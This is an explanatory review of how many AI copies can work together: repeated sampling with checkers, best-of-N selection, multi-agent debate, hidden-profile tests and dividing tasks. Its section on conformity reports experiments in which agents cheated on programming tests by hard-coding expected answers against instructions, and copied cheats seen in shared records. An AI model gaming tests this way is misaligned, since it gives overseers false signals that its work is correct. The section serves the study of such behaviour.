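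For papers, the finding that larger teams produce less disruptive work now looks doubtful. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) point out that a paper with a long reference list automatically scores lower on the disruption index, because later papers are more likely to cite something on the list, and larger teams cite more references. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length, disruption rose with team size. They also built a new index that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. Scores on this index rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it distinguished Nobel-winning papers from ordinary ones much better than the old index did.

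But the new index also depends on how often researchers cite a paper. For example, two papers might each have one reference, and 100 other papers might cite each of those references. If no paper cites both a paper and its reference, a paper with 1,000 citations scores 0.91 and one with 10 scores 0.09. Large teams tend to get more citations, so part of the rise may reflect popularity. The old index has the same weakness, so it is unclear whether larger teams do more original work or less.

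Neither study measures output per person. Wu and colleagues found that teams of ten were 50% more likely than solo authors to write a highly cited paper. If each team member spent as long on the paper as a solo author does, the ten could have written ten papers separately and had ten chances of success. But co-authors divide their time among several papers, so we don't know how their output per person compares with that of solo authors.

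### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries. The World Team had a day to vote on each reply and played the move with the most votes. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. According to Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World*, Kasparov often couldn't tell who was ahead and spent more energy on this game than on any other in his career.

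The World Team played so well in 1999 because it was better coordinated than an earlier World Team, which another former world champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten. Voting alone cannot explain such strong play, since 2.4% of the voters chose an illegal move on one turn. Microsoft had appointed four young experts to recommend moves, and one of them, the fifteen-year-old US women's champion Irina Krush, also took part in the team's online forum. She collected the best ideas from the forum and from stronger players, and published them as an analysis tree, a record of possible moves with the replies and refutations people had found. Nielsen argues that the tree kept people from spending time on moves that others had already refuted. Krush's recommendation won every vote from move 10 to move 50.

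The group that did the analysis was therefore far smaller than the electorate. In *The Kasparov-World Match*, Marko and Haworth (1999) estimate that 10 to 20 people formed the core of regular unofficial analysts, and report that at least 90% of voters saw only the four experts' recommendations. A chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay argued that Kasparov was really playing Krush and a few grandmasters, and that two or three grandmasters with a day for each move would be a match for him anyway. The extra time probably accounted for some of the team's strength.

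Still, other people's ideas changed the game. In *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, Krush and Regan (1999) write that Krush found the surprising tenth move herself, but the fifteenth was grandmaster Jonathan Speelman's idea. Before the sixteenth, grandmaster Alexander Khalifman emailed Krush to point out a mistake in her analysis of another move, and she switched to the one that the team played.

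The team's coordination broke down in the endgame. On move 51 the forum's preferred move narrowly lost the vote to a weaker one. On move 54 the team followed Krush's recommendation and turned a drawn position into a lost one. Four moves later, email problems delayed her advice, and the voters chose a move that the forum's analysts knew would lose quickly. Relying on one coordinator gave the team access to many people's ideas, but also made it vulnerable to her mistakes and email problems.

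### Which losses apply to copies of an AI?

Copies have less reason to slack than people do. Effort doesn't tire them, and a developer can record everything each copy does. Records may not be enough to prevent slacking, though, since the workers in the mapping experiment slacked even though they knew they were being monitored. A model might also have learned to check less carefully when it expects others to check. The experiment with pretend partners would be easy to repeat on an AI. A developer could run many copies from the same starting point, tell half of them that five other agents were working on the task, and compare the results.

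New AI copies need almost no training when they join a project. Each starts with all of the model's general skills and only needs to learn about the project, which it can do by reading the files instead of taking up an experienced colleague's time. A developer can also start new copies from a saved context, which gives them everything the first agent had learned, including its misunderstandings. Adding agents to a late project is therefore much less likely to delay it than adding people.

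Copies communicate faster than people, but the number of pairs grows in the same way. Suppose each of 500 agents writes a 500-token progress report and reads everyone else's. Each one reads about 250,000 tokens, which would take a person more than twelve hours. An agent can read them much faster, but the group has to process 125 million tokens for one round of updates, and the reports fill up each agent's context. In a hierarchy of groups of five, most agents would read only 2,000 tokens, but they would depend on summaries, as people in a large organisation do.

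Conflicting interests are probably a smaller problem for AI copies too. Krush complained about people competing to name chess variations after themselves, and some participants claimed to have rigged votes. Copies of one model don't compete for pay or promotion. They can still work against each other if their instructions conflict, for example when one agent must finish quickly and another must reject anything imperfect. And if training has given the model a bad goal, every copy is likely to share it, whereas somebody on a human team might object.

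Duplicated ideas are the one loss likely to be worse for copies than for people. If 100 people each choose at random among 100 equally promising approaches, they will try about 63 different ones, because some will choose the same approach. Copies tend to favour the same approaches. If they all choose from the same ten, they will try at most ten, however many copies there are. A shared record like Krush's tree can prevent repeated work, and an orchestrator can assign a different approach to each agent. But the orchestrator is often a copy of the same model, so it may well miss the same approaches as the other copies.

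## Many independent attempts with a checker

The simplest way to use many copies is repeated sampling, in which a developer gives the same problem to the same model many times and keeps an answer that passes a check. The copies don't need to communicate, and they don't need an orchestrator. The attempts differ because the model chooses each token partly at random.

### How coverage grows

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt. All of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

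coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so coverage (the chance that at least one succeeds) is about 63%. With a thousand attempts, coverage is about 99.996%.

| Attempts (k) | Coverage, p = 10% | Coverage, p = 1% | Coverage, p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 0.1% |
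| 100 | 99.997% | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 99.996% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 63% |

While coverage is low, ten times as many attempts give almost ten times the chance of success. The gains shrink once k passes 1/p.

The formula holds even though copies share blind spots, because attempts at one problem from the same prompt are independent. A blind spot makes p low for all of them, and if p is zero, more attempts won't help.

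### Large Language Monkeys

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage on five benchmarks. Two Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each problem in four of them: GSM8K (school maths), MATH (harder maths), CodeContests (competitive programming) and MiniF2F-MATH (proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step). On the fifth, SWE-bench Lite, which consists of issues from real software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made up to 250 attempts at each issue.

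Coverage rose on all five. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time scored 43% with one attempt. Some very weak models also made large gains. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH.

Some of Pythia's successes were probably lucky guesses, because only the final answer counted. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which the smaller Llama model had answered a GSM8K problem correctly, and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them, but that model was much stronger than Pythia and the problems were easier. On CodeContests, where a guess is very unlikely to pass, none of the eight Pythia models solved any problem in 10,000 attempts.

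### Why coverage follows a power law

On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Progress over a whole benchmark is much slower because some problems are far harder than others. Suppose a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time on average. If the success rate is 10% on every problem, 100 attempts at each will solve nearly all of them. If it is 20% on half the problems and 0.02% on the rest, 100 attempts at each will solve the easier half but only about 2% of the harder half, or about 51% of the benchmark.

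Brown and colleagues found that coverage over a benchmark usually follows a curve of the form

coverage ≈ exp(−ak^(−b))

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. Once coverage is high, ak^(−b) is nearly the same as the share of problems still unsolved, so that share falls as a power of k.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out where the power law comes from in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below about 1/k, so the unsolved share depends on how many problems have a very small p. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1), and ten times as many attempts cut it to about a tenth. More generally, they proved that the exponent is b when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). A smaller b means more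 very hard problems. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the unsolved share.

For SWE-bench Lite, a curve of this form through the scores for one and 250 attempts has a b of about 0.21. It reaches 80% at roughly 24,000 attempts per issue. That is far beyond the data, but it gives an idea of how many attempts the last problems could take.

### The selection gap

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but a user still has to identify the right attempt. An automatic verifier, such as a good set of tests, can do this, so gains in coverage become gains in performance. Without one, the user may fail to pick the right answer for most of the problems covered. Increasing the smaller Llama model's attempts on MATH from 100 to 10,000 raised its coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. Brown and colleagues tried to select the right answers by majority vote, by a reward model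 (a model trained to score answers), and by a vote weighted by those scores. The best result rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

With voting, accuracy levels off because the vote settles on the model's most common answer. It also levels off with a learned judge, because the judge sometimes accepts wrong answers and more attempts produce more of them. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and 1% of attempts are right. Out of 10,000 attempts, it will accept 90 right answers and 495 wrong ones, so only 15% of accepted answers are right. The proportion is the same with a million attempts. For 90% of accepted answers to be right, the judge could accept only about one in a thousand wrong answers, and even fewer on problems where a smaller share of attempts is right.

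Having the judge assess each program several times helps a little. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a model with 36 billion parameters to judge its own programs, and tested it on 456 hard problems from programming competitions. With eight attempts per problem, an early version of the model picked a correct program for about 43% of problems when it judged each program once, and about 48% when it judged each one eight times. At least one of the eight programs was correct for about 54% of problems. Repeated judging averages out the judge's random errors, but not the mistakes it makes every time.

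Even a few simple tests can be better than a judge at picking out a correct program. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five low-cost models each write three programs for each of 100 competition problems. Of the 500 sets of three, 457 contained a correct program.

| How the program was chosen | Correct submissions out of 500 |
|---|---|
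| The same model reads all three and picks one | 376 |
| As above, but keep the first program if the model makes no usable choice | 437 |
| Keep the program that passes most of the examples in the problem statement | 453 |

The tests recovered nearly everything and cost less. However, three quarters of the judge's losses came from returning no usable choice, which is easy to fix and has little to do with its judgement. In mathematics, where there were no examples to run, the judge got 186 of 292 problems right and voting got 182, a difference that could be due to chance.

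Tests can be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different results when run twice on the same solution. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the benchmark listed as correct.

### What proof checkers change

For mathematics, Lean closes most of the selection gap because it accepts a proof only if every step follows, however many wrong proofs come before the right one. A search can also stop at the first success, so nobody has to choose k in advance. If p is 1%, such a search needs 100 attempts on average. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system that searches for proofs about software this way, with agents working in parallel until the checker accepts a complete proof.

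Lean makes a bigger difference by checking parts of a proof separately. Suppose a proof has ten steps, and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. Only one in ten billion attempts at the whole proof succeeds. If the checker confirms each step before the model goes on to the next, each step takes ten tries on average, and the whole proof takes about a hundred. This only works if a person or an agent can first break the proof into the right steps.

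Google DeepMind used Lean to search for proofs of open problems posed by Paul Erdős. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that DeepMind's most elaborate agent solved 9 of the 353 problems it attempted, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each solution cost about forty times that. The agent used an evolutionary algorithm to coordinate several subagents, but *DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus Solves 9 Open Erdős Problems Using Formal Verification* (2026), a blog post, reports that a basic agent that alternated between writing and checking could reproduce all nine solutions. Checking with Lean may therefore have mattered more than the coordination. Lean also checked the much larger proof by OpenAI's 10,000 agents, which a later section describes.

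A large search is also good at finding loopholes. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of fooling the checker, the formula used for coverage gives a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts will fool it. The software-proof system therefore runs a separate final check, which also lists the axioms each proof relies on. But Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the question a mathematician had in mind, so a valid proof can be useless if the statement is flawed. The Decoder reports that Google DeepMind's agents found flawed formal statements in the literature.

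### The best of N attempts

Many tasks have no single right answer. Some chip designs save more power than others, for example, and a developer wants the best one. In best-of-N sampling, N copies each make an attempt, and the developer keeps the attempt with the highest score.

If the quality of attempts follows a normal distribution, the expected best of N, in standard deviations above the average, is

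E(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N − 1) dx

Here φ(x) is the density of the normal distribution at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single attempt falls below x. For the best attempt to be at x, one of the N must land there and the other N − 1 must fall below it. Suppose the designs save 5% of a chip's power on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point.

| Attempts (N) | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Power saved by the best design |
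|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 8.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 9.9% |

Going from a thousand copies to a million improves the best result about as much as going from one copy to ten. One attempt in 44 is more than two standard deviations above average, one in 741 is more than three, one in about 32,000 is more than four, and one in 3.5 million is more than five. Exceeding three standard deviations therefore takes 17 times as many attempts as exceeding two, four takes 43 times as many as three, and five takes 110 times as many as four. These ratios grow because the density is proportional to exp(−x²/2), which falls by a larger factor with each further standard deviation. A better model whose designs saved 10% on average would match the best of the million copies with one ordinary attempt.

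An inaccurate judge reduces the gain further. If its errors are random, normally distributed and vary as much as quality does, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71, and every figure in the middle column must be multiplied by 0.71. The attempt it picks from a million is then only 3.44 standard deviations above average, little better than the one a perfect judge would pick from a thousand.

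These figures may be too pessimistic for research, where a few ideas can be worth far more than the rest. If the logarithm of an idea's value is normally distributed, each further standard deviation multiplies the value instead of adding to it. But copies of one model tend to favour the same ideas, which makes the standard deviation smaller.

### Products and current models

AI companies have sold parallel attempts as a premium feature since 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), xAI's Grok 4 Heavy and OpenAI's o3-pro ran several instances on the same task, and products like Grok 4 Heavy and GPT-5 Pro were more capable and reliable than their single-instance counterparts. Google's Deep Think mode explores several hypotheses in parallel (Doshi, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, 2025).

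It is hard to tell from the companies' scores how much the extra copies contribute. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. But the two systems are built on different versions of Gemini, and the comparison does not control for compute.

Whether a cheap model with many attempts can replace an expensive one depends on the models available and their prices at the time. In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that five attempts by DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite issues for a total of $10.80, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. But in October 2026, Yang and colleagues found that three attempts and a judge raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 46 to 52 correct answers on 60 hard maths problems, at $0.176 per problem, while Claude Opus 5.5 got 57 right with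 one attempt each, at $0.103. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, which are about half as high, Flash was slightly cheaper than Opus but still less accurate.

Training can also teach a model to combine attempts instead of picking one. *PaCoRe* (2026) describes a system that runs many attempts in parallel, condenses their results into short messages, and gives these to the next round of attempts. With this training, a model with only 8 billion parameters scored higher than GPT-5 on problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, though it used up to millions of tokens per problem. On programming problems, a similar model without the training did not improve with the extra compute.

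### More attempts or longer thinking?

A model can criticise and revise one attempt instead of spending the same number of tokens on new attempts. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on their 456 programming problems. One attempt took about 60,000 tokens and solved about 34% of the problems.

| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel attempts, ranked by the model | 160,000 | 45% |
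| One attempt with repeated revision | 160,000 | 49% |
| One attempt with repeated revision | 500,000 | 55% |
| Sixteen parallel attempts, each with repeated revision | 7.6 million | 61% |

Revision did better with the same number of tokens, but it levelled off at 55%. Parallel attempts then helped because they explored different strategies, but the last 6 points took about fifteen times as many tokens. Much of this increase was due to the lack of a perfect checker. With one, 16 unrevised attempts by a closely related model would have scored about the same using roughly a million tokens.

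Gu, De and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*. On competition problems in mathematics and programming, models did better when they produced answers independently than when they produced the same number in sequence, with earlier answers in view. The main cause seemed to be that models explored less once they had seen an earlier answer. They thought for far fewer tokens and often repeated themselves almost word for word. Voting over the successive answers did not close the gap. The longer context did not explain it either, because adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt did not hurt performance.

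Two differences between the experiments may help explain why their results seem to conflict. Gu and colleagues matched the number of answers, but the successive answers used fewer tokens, which favoured independent attempts. Zhang and colleagues had also trained their model to find and correct faults in its work, while most of the models in the other experiment were only told to answer again or to look for problems. Revising an answer can probably work better than starting again only if the model has useful criticism to work from.

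A checker can supply some of that criticism. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers in one session. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the extra submissions raised the share of questions solved by 25.2 percentage points when the models were told after each submission whether it was right, and by 9.3 points when they were not. Both figures count a question as solved if any submission was right, so feedback helped by keeping the models searching, not just by identifying the right answer.

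McFadyen and colleagues also found that parallel attempts helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks where an agent works in a persistent environment, such as a software project. Each step of a long project builds on earlier ones, so ten agents that each do the first hour of a ten-hour job leave it unfinished. Each independent attempt also needs a fresh copy of the environment, which is easy to provide for a programming exercise but impossible once an agent has sent an email or made a purchase.

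The gains from longer thinking level off later in newer models. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving fairly early, while their successors generally kept improving with larger token budgets, in some cases up to the 10-million-token limit. A developer with a newer model may therefore do better to let each copy think for longer before running more copies.

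## Agents that discuss: debate, conformity and hidden information

Agents that vote or make separate attempts never see each other's work. If agents discuss the problem instead, one might notice a mistake in another's reasoning or supply a fact that the others lack, but it might also talk the others out of a right answer.

### How multi-agent debate works

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure that many later studies copied. Several copies of a model first answer a question separately. A program then adds the other agents' answers and reasoning to each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer. The agents can repeat this for several rounds, and they usually end up agreeing.

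Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds. They tried 100 arithmetic problems and 100 school maths problems:

| Method | Arithmetic | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One agent that reviews its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Three agents that vote | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Three agents that debate | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Debate raised the score on a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge from 63.9% to 71.1%. Sometimes every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the initial answers cannot do. Accuracy on arithmetic rose with more agents, and with more rounds of debate up to about four.

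The agents gave in to each other rather easily, and Du and colleagues suspected that this came from training on human feedback. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn slowed the debates but improved the final answers.

The comparison did not give debate and voting equal compute. If each message were half as long as an attempt, the debate would have used as much compute as nine attempts, while the vote used only three answers. Debate's four-point lead on school maths could also be due to chance, since each score has a margin of error of nearly four points, but its lead on arithmetic is too large to be explained that way.

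### Debate against voting

Later comparisons were less favourable. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (*Should we be going MAD?*, 2023) tested several debate designs on seven sets of questions, again with GPT-3.5, and found that debate did not reliably beat a vote or other methods without discussion. Results depended heavily on the settings. In one design, a prompt tells a second agent to contradict the first, and a judge then decides. The final answers were worse than the first agent's initial answers.

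When Smit and colleagues told the agent to agree 90% of the time instead, this design went from the worst method on a large medical test to the best. But they chose 90% using 376 questions from the same test, so some of the gain may not carry over to new questions. On a small set of arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers, more disagreement worked better. To choose the setting well, a developer would need to know roughly how often the first answer is right.

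Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured how much of debate's advantage comes simply from having several answers to count. Five copies of a small model answered the questions in seven tests, and the experimenters took a vote before any discussion and again after it. The average scores were:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
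| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Longer debates did worse than shorter ones. With Qwen, voting had a higher average score than debate only because of the two mathematics tests. On arithmetic, voting scored 99%, compared with 76% after two rounds of debate. On the other five tests, which covered medicine, logic, common sense and similar subjects, voting averaged 69.1% and two rounds of debate averaged 70.3%. With a larger Qwen model and with GPT-4, the two methods scored about the same.

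Choi and colleagues also found that the way answers were extracted may have skewed earlier results. A program extracts each agent's final answer from its text, and it can miss a correct answer written in an unexpected format. Debate scored 75% and voting 67% on school maths with the extraction method from Du and colleagues' study. When Choi and colleagues told the agents exactly how to mark their final answers, debate scored 89% and voting 94%. Some of debate's original advantage may therefore have come from agents formatting their answers more consistently after reading each other's.

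### Why discussion may not help on average

Choi and colleagues have a theory of why discussion adds so little. In their model, an agent's belief is a number of points for each possible answer. The agent picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to its points. The agent then reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds one point to an answer for each agent that chose it.

Suppose five identical agents have 10 points each, 6 of them for the right answer. Each agent is right with probability 60%, so on average three of the five choose the right answer. Each agent then has 9 points out of 15 for it, which is still 60%. More generally, if an agent has A points, a share p of them for the right answer, and it reads n answers from agents with the same belief, its expected belief after the round is

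(pA + pn) / (A + n) = p

In mathematics, a martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Gains and losses cancel out over many debates, but a single debate can still change the agents' belief in the correct answer. If all five agents happen to be right, it rises to 11/15, or 73%, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 6/15, or 40%.

Discussion makes the agents more alike, which increases the correlation between their errors. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If discussion makes them unanimous without changing their average accuracy, the group is right only 60% of the time. This would explain why voting can work better before a discussion than after it.

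The result holds when identical agents all read each other, but it can fail when each agent reads only its neighbours in a line or a ring. It also makes a more doubtful assumption, that agents count answers without judging the arguments for them. A valid proof may well persuade more agents than a flawed one, and then the right answer would gain support in every round.

Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a right answer once they had given it. After five rounds, Qwen's average score was 83%, compared with about 71% for ordinary debate and 77% for a simple vote. A developer doesn't have the answer key, but a reliable verifier could do the same job. Choi and colleagues also tried a method that needs neither, in which agents keep any answer that matches the majority. It scored 75%, better than ordinary debate but still below the vote.

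The data only partly fit the theory. On most tests, the agents' average accuracy changed little between the first round of debate and the fifth. But on arithmetic problems, Qwen's accuracy fell from 81% when it worked alone to an average of 54% per agent in the first round of debate. Random influence would not cause a fall that large. The agents may have had trouble with the longer prompts, or run out of space, since the experiment limited each reply to 512 tokens.

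Most of this evidence also concerns one kind of debate, in which every agent reads every other agent's full answer and the group then votes. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that researchers had mostly settled on this design by convention, without systematically comparing it with the alternatives.

How well a debate works seems to depend on the agents' incentives. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that agents competing to win will mislead each other, while agents seeking consensus will drop useful objections too early. Their own design rewards neither winning nor agreement, and it was better at finding errors than earlier kinds of debate. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that cooperative debate did better than adversarial debate. In that study ordinary debate also beat a single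 agent on most tests, but the single agent answered only once, so the comparison doesn't show whether a vote without debate would have done as well.

### What happens as the conversation grows

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of one to eight copies of the same model to find the best team size for discussion. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, and each read everything said so far. The first agent then wrote the final answer.

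With small models (7 or 8 billion parameters), adding agents lowered accuracy. With larger ones (70 or 72 billion), accuracy often rose at first, peaked at a small number of agents and then fell. The best number of agents depended on the subject. Adding agents hurt accuracy most in mathematics and formal logic, where one wrong step can spoil all the later ones. In a philosophy discussion that Li and colleagues examined, groups of four or five agents filled the conversation with apologies, thanks and praise, and some agents confused two of Aristotle's concepts.

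The decline might have happened because longer conversations are harder to read, not because the agents disagreed. To check, Li and colleagues added meaningless text to make every conversation the same length. On abstract algebra, the larger Qwen model still did best with four agents, scoring 73%, compared with 61% with two and 65% with eight, so length alone probably does not explain the decline. Accuracy also fell in larger groups when the agents used AutoGen, a program that lets them debate in a group chat.

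The exact peak is unreliable because the experimenters used only 17 questions per subject and ran each three times. The fall from 73% to 65% is a difference of four answers out of 51. Li and colleagues also apply their rule only where at least two team sizes did as well as a single agent, which excludes cases where discussion only did harm. Their result is stronger evidence that adding participants can make a discussion worse than it is evidence that four is the best number of participants.

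Here too, the total amount of reading grows much faster than the number of agents. By the time the first agent has written the answer, a group of four has read 78 messages in total, and a group of eight has read 300.

Tran and Kiela found that single agents generally matched or beat teams with the same number of thinking tokens. To see how the teams lost, they examined the questions on which Gemini 2.5 Flash and a chain of its copies gave different results. On 124 questions, only the single agent was right, and on 72, only the chain was.

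When only the chain was right, it had usually considered more people, places and other candidate answers. When only the single agent was right, the chain had often drifted from the question. In 23 of those cases, the right answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer.

Both systems were right on another 265 of the 1,175 questions. Because they made different mistakes, a perfect judge choosing between their answers would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent and 29% for the chain. Combining them could therefore help, but only if someone could tell which answer was right.

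The chain did better than the single agent when Tran and Kiela masked most of the words in a text or replaced them with random ones. But the single agent stayed ahead when they lengthened the text with irrelevant sentences. The study therefore does not show that length alone favours a team, though its texts were too short to strain a model's context much.

### When each agent knows something different

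In all these experiments, the agents received the same question and the same evidence. Discussion can help more when each agent knows something the others don't. Psychologists test this in people using a task called a hidden profile, in which the facts everybody knows point to the wrong choice.

Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the first candidate's three strengths. The second candidate has four strengths, but each agent knows only one, and no two know the same one. If they vote without discussion, all four will wrongly choose the first candidate, because each knows of three strengths for the first and only one for the second. If they pool what they know, the second candidate wins by four strengths to three.

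Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this kind with groups of four copies of a Claude model. Each group discussed two options in an area such as hiring, investment or buying property, and then each agent voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model. Groups of Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

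Most of the groups did worse than the 50% expected from chance. The models could weigh the evidence, since one informed agent could do it alone. In groups, agents either didn't mention what only they knew or didn't take it seriously when another agent mentioned it. Mythos 5's much better score suggests that this weakness shrinks as models improve, but its groups still chose wrongly about 15% of the time on a task that was easy for one informed agent.

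Making agents more willing to believe each other would not be a safe remedy. When Anthropic also tested agents that received reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied, the weaker models were too trusting. Agents need to consider a lone dissenter's claims fairly without believing everything they are told.

Larger groups could make the problem worse. Suppose each agent that knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. In a group of four, a fact that all of them know comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one agent knows comes up 30% of the time. In a group of a hundred, about thirty agents on average will mention the shared fact. The chance that anyone mentions the private fact is still 30%, and the group may overlook it among so many repetitions of the shared one.

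The high score of the single agent suggests a way round this. An orchestrator could ask every agent to list its facts before any of them gives an opinion, then let one agent decide from the full list. This should work as long as the list fits in one context and the agents can tell which of their facts are relevant. But a swarm that has read ten thousand documents would have to omit most of what it read, and an agent may not be able to tell that a detail matters until it sees what another agent has found.

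### How conformity can spread cheating

People often go along with a group even when they have reason to think it is wrong, and language models seem to do the same. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Shehata and Li in which agents worked out the right answer and then dropped it to agree with the rest. They also cite Flint and colleagues, who found that adding agents can make a group more likely to settle on something undesirable or to reach no agreement, so bigger groups do not reliably correct their members.

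Agents can also copy behaviour that their instructions forbid. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. The instructions prohibited cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

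Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

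In the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions that told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Team size was not the cause, since only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the record was empty and the instructions left out that sentence.

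A cheat in the record could influence other agents in two ways. The "accepted" label suggests that cheating is allowed, and the code shows how to do it. Vaid separated these effects by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. The label made a large difference, but seeing a method that worked was often enough for agents to cheat. When the cheat was marked as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When a further line said that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.

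Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after it began cheating to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But the cheating did not always persist. None of the agents cheated when the same networks moved on to a second problem.

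Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. In a team where the record showed one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents copied it. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In a similar experiment where the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying cheats than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task. The experiments also made cheating unusually tempting, because no honest solution could pass.

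Even rare cheating could matter in a large swarm. If each agent independently has a 7% chance of cheating, at least one agent in a group of 256 will almost certainly cheat, and if all the agents read a shared record, the whole swarm can see the cheat in the next round. But removing the record would make it harder for agents to build on each other's good ideas. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it has also passed hidden tests, which would stop many cheats from entering the record as successes.

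## Dividing one task among agents: Google's controlled comparison and trained teams

When agents vote or debate, each works on the whole question. Agents can also divide a task, with each doing one part before the results are combined. How much this helps depends on whether the parts can be done at the same time and how well the agents coordinate.

### Five ways to organise the work

A team led by Google compared several ways of organising agents under controlled conditions. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave the same tasks, prompts and tools to single agents and to four kinds of team:

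- In an independent team, the agents work in parallel without communicating, and their outputs are simply joined together at the end.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator hands out the parts, checks the results and combines them.
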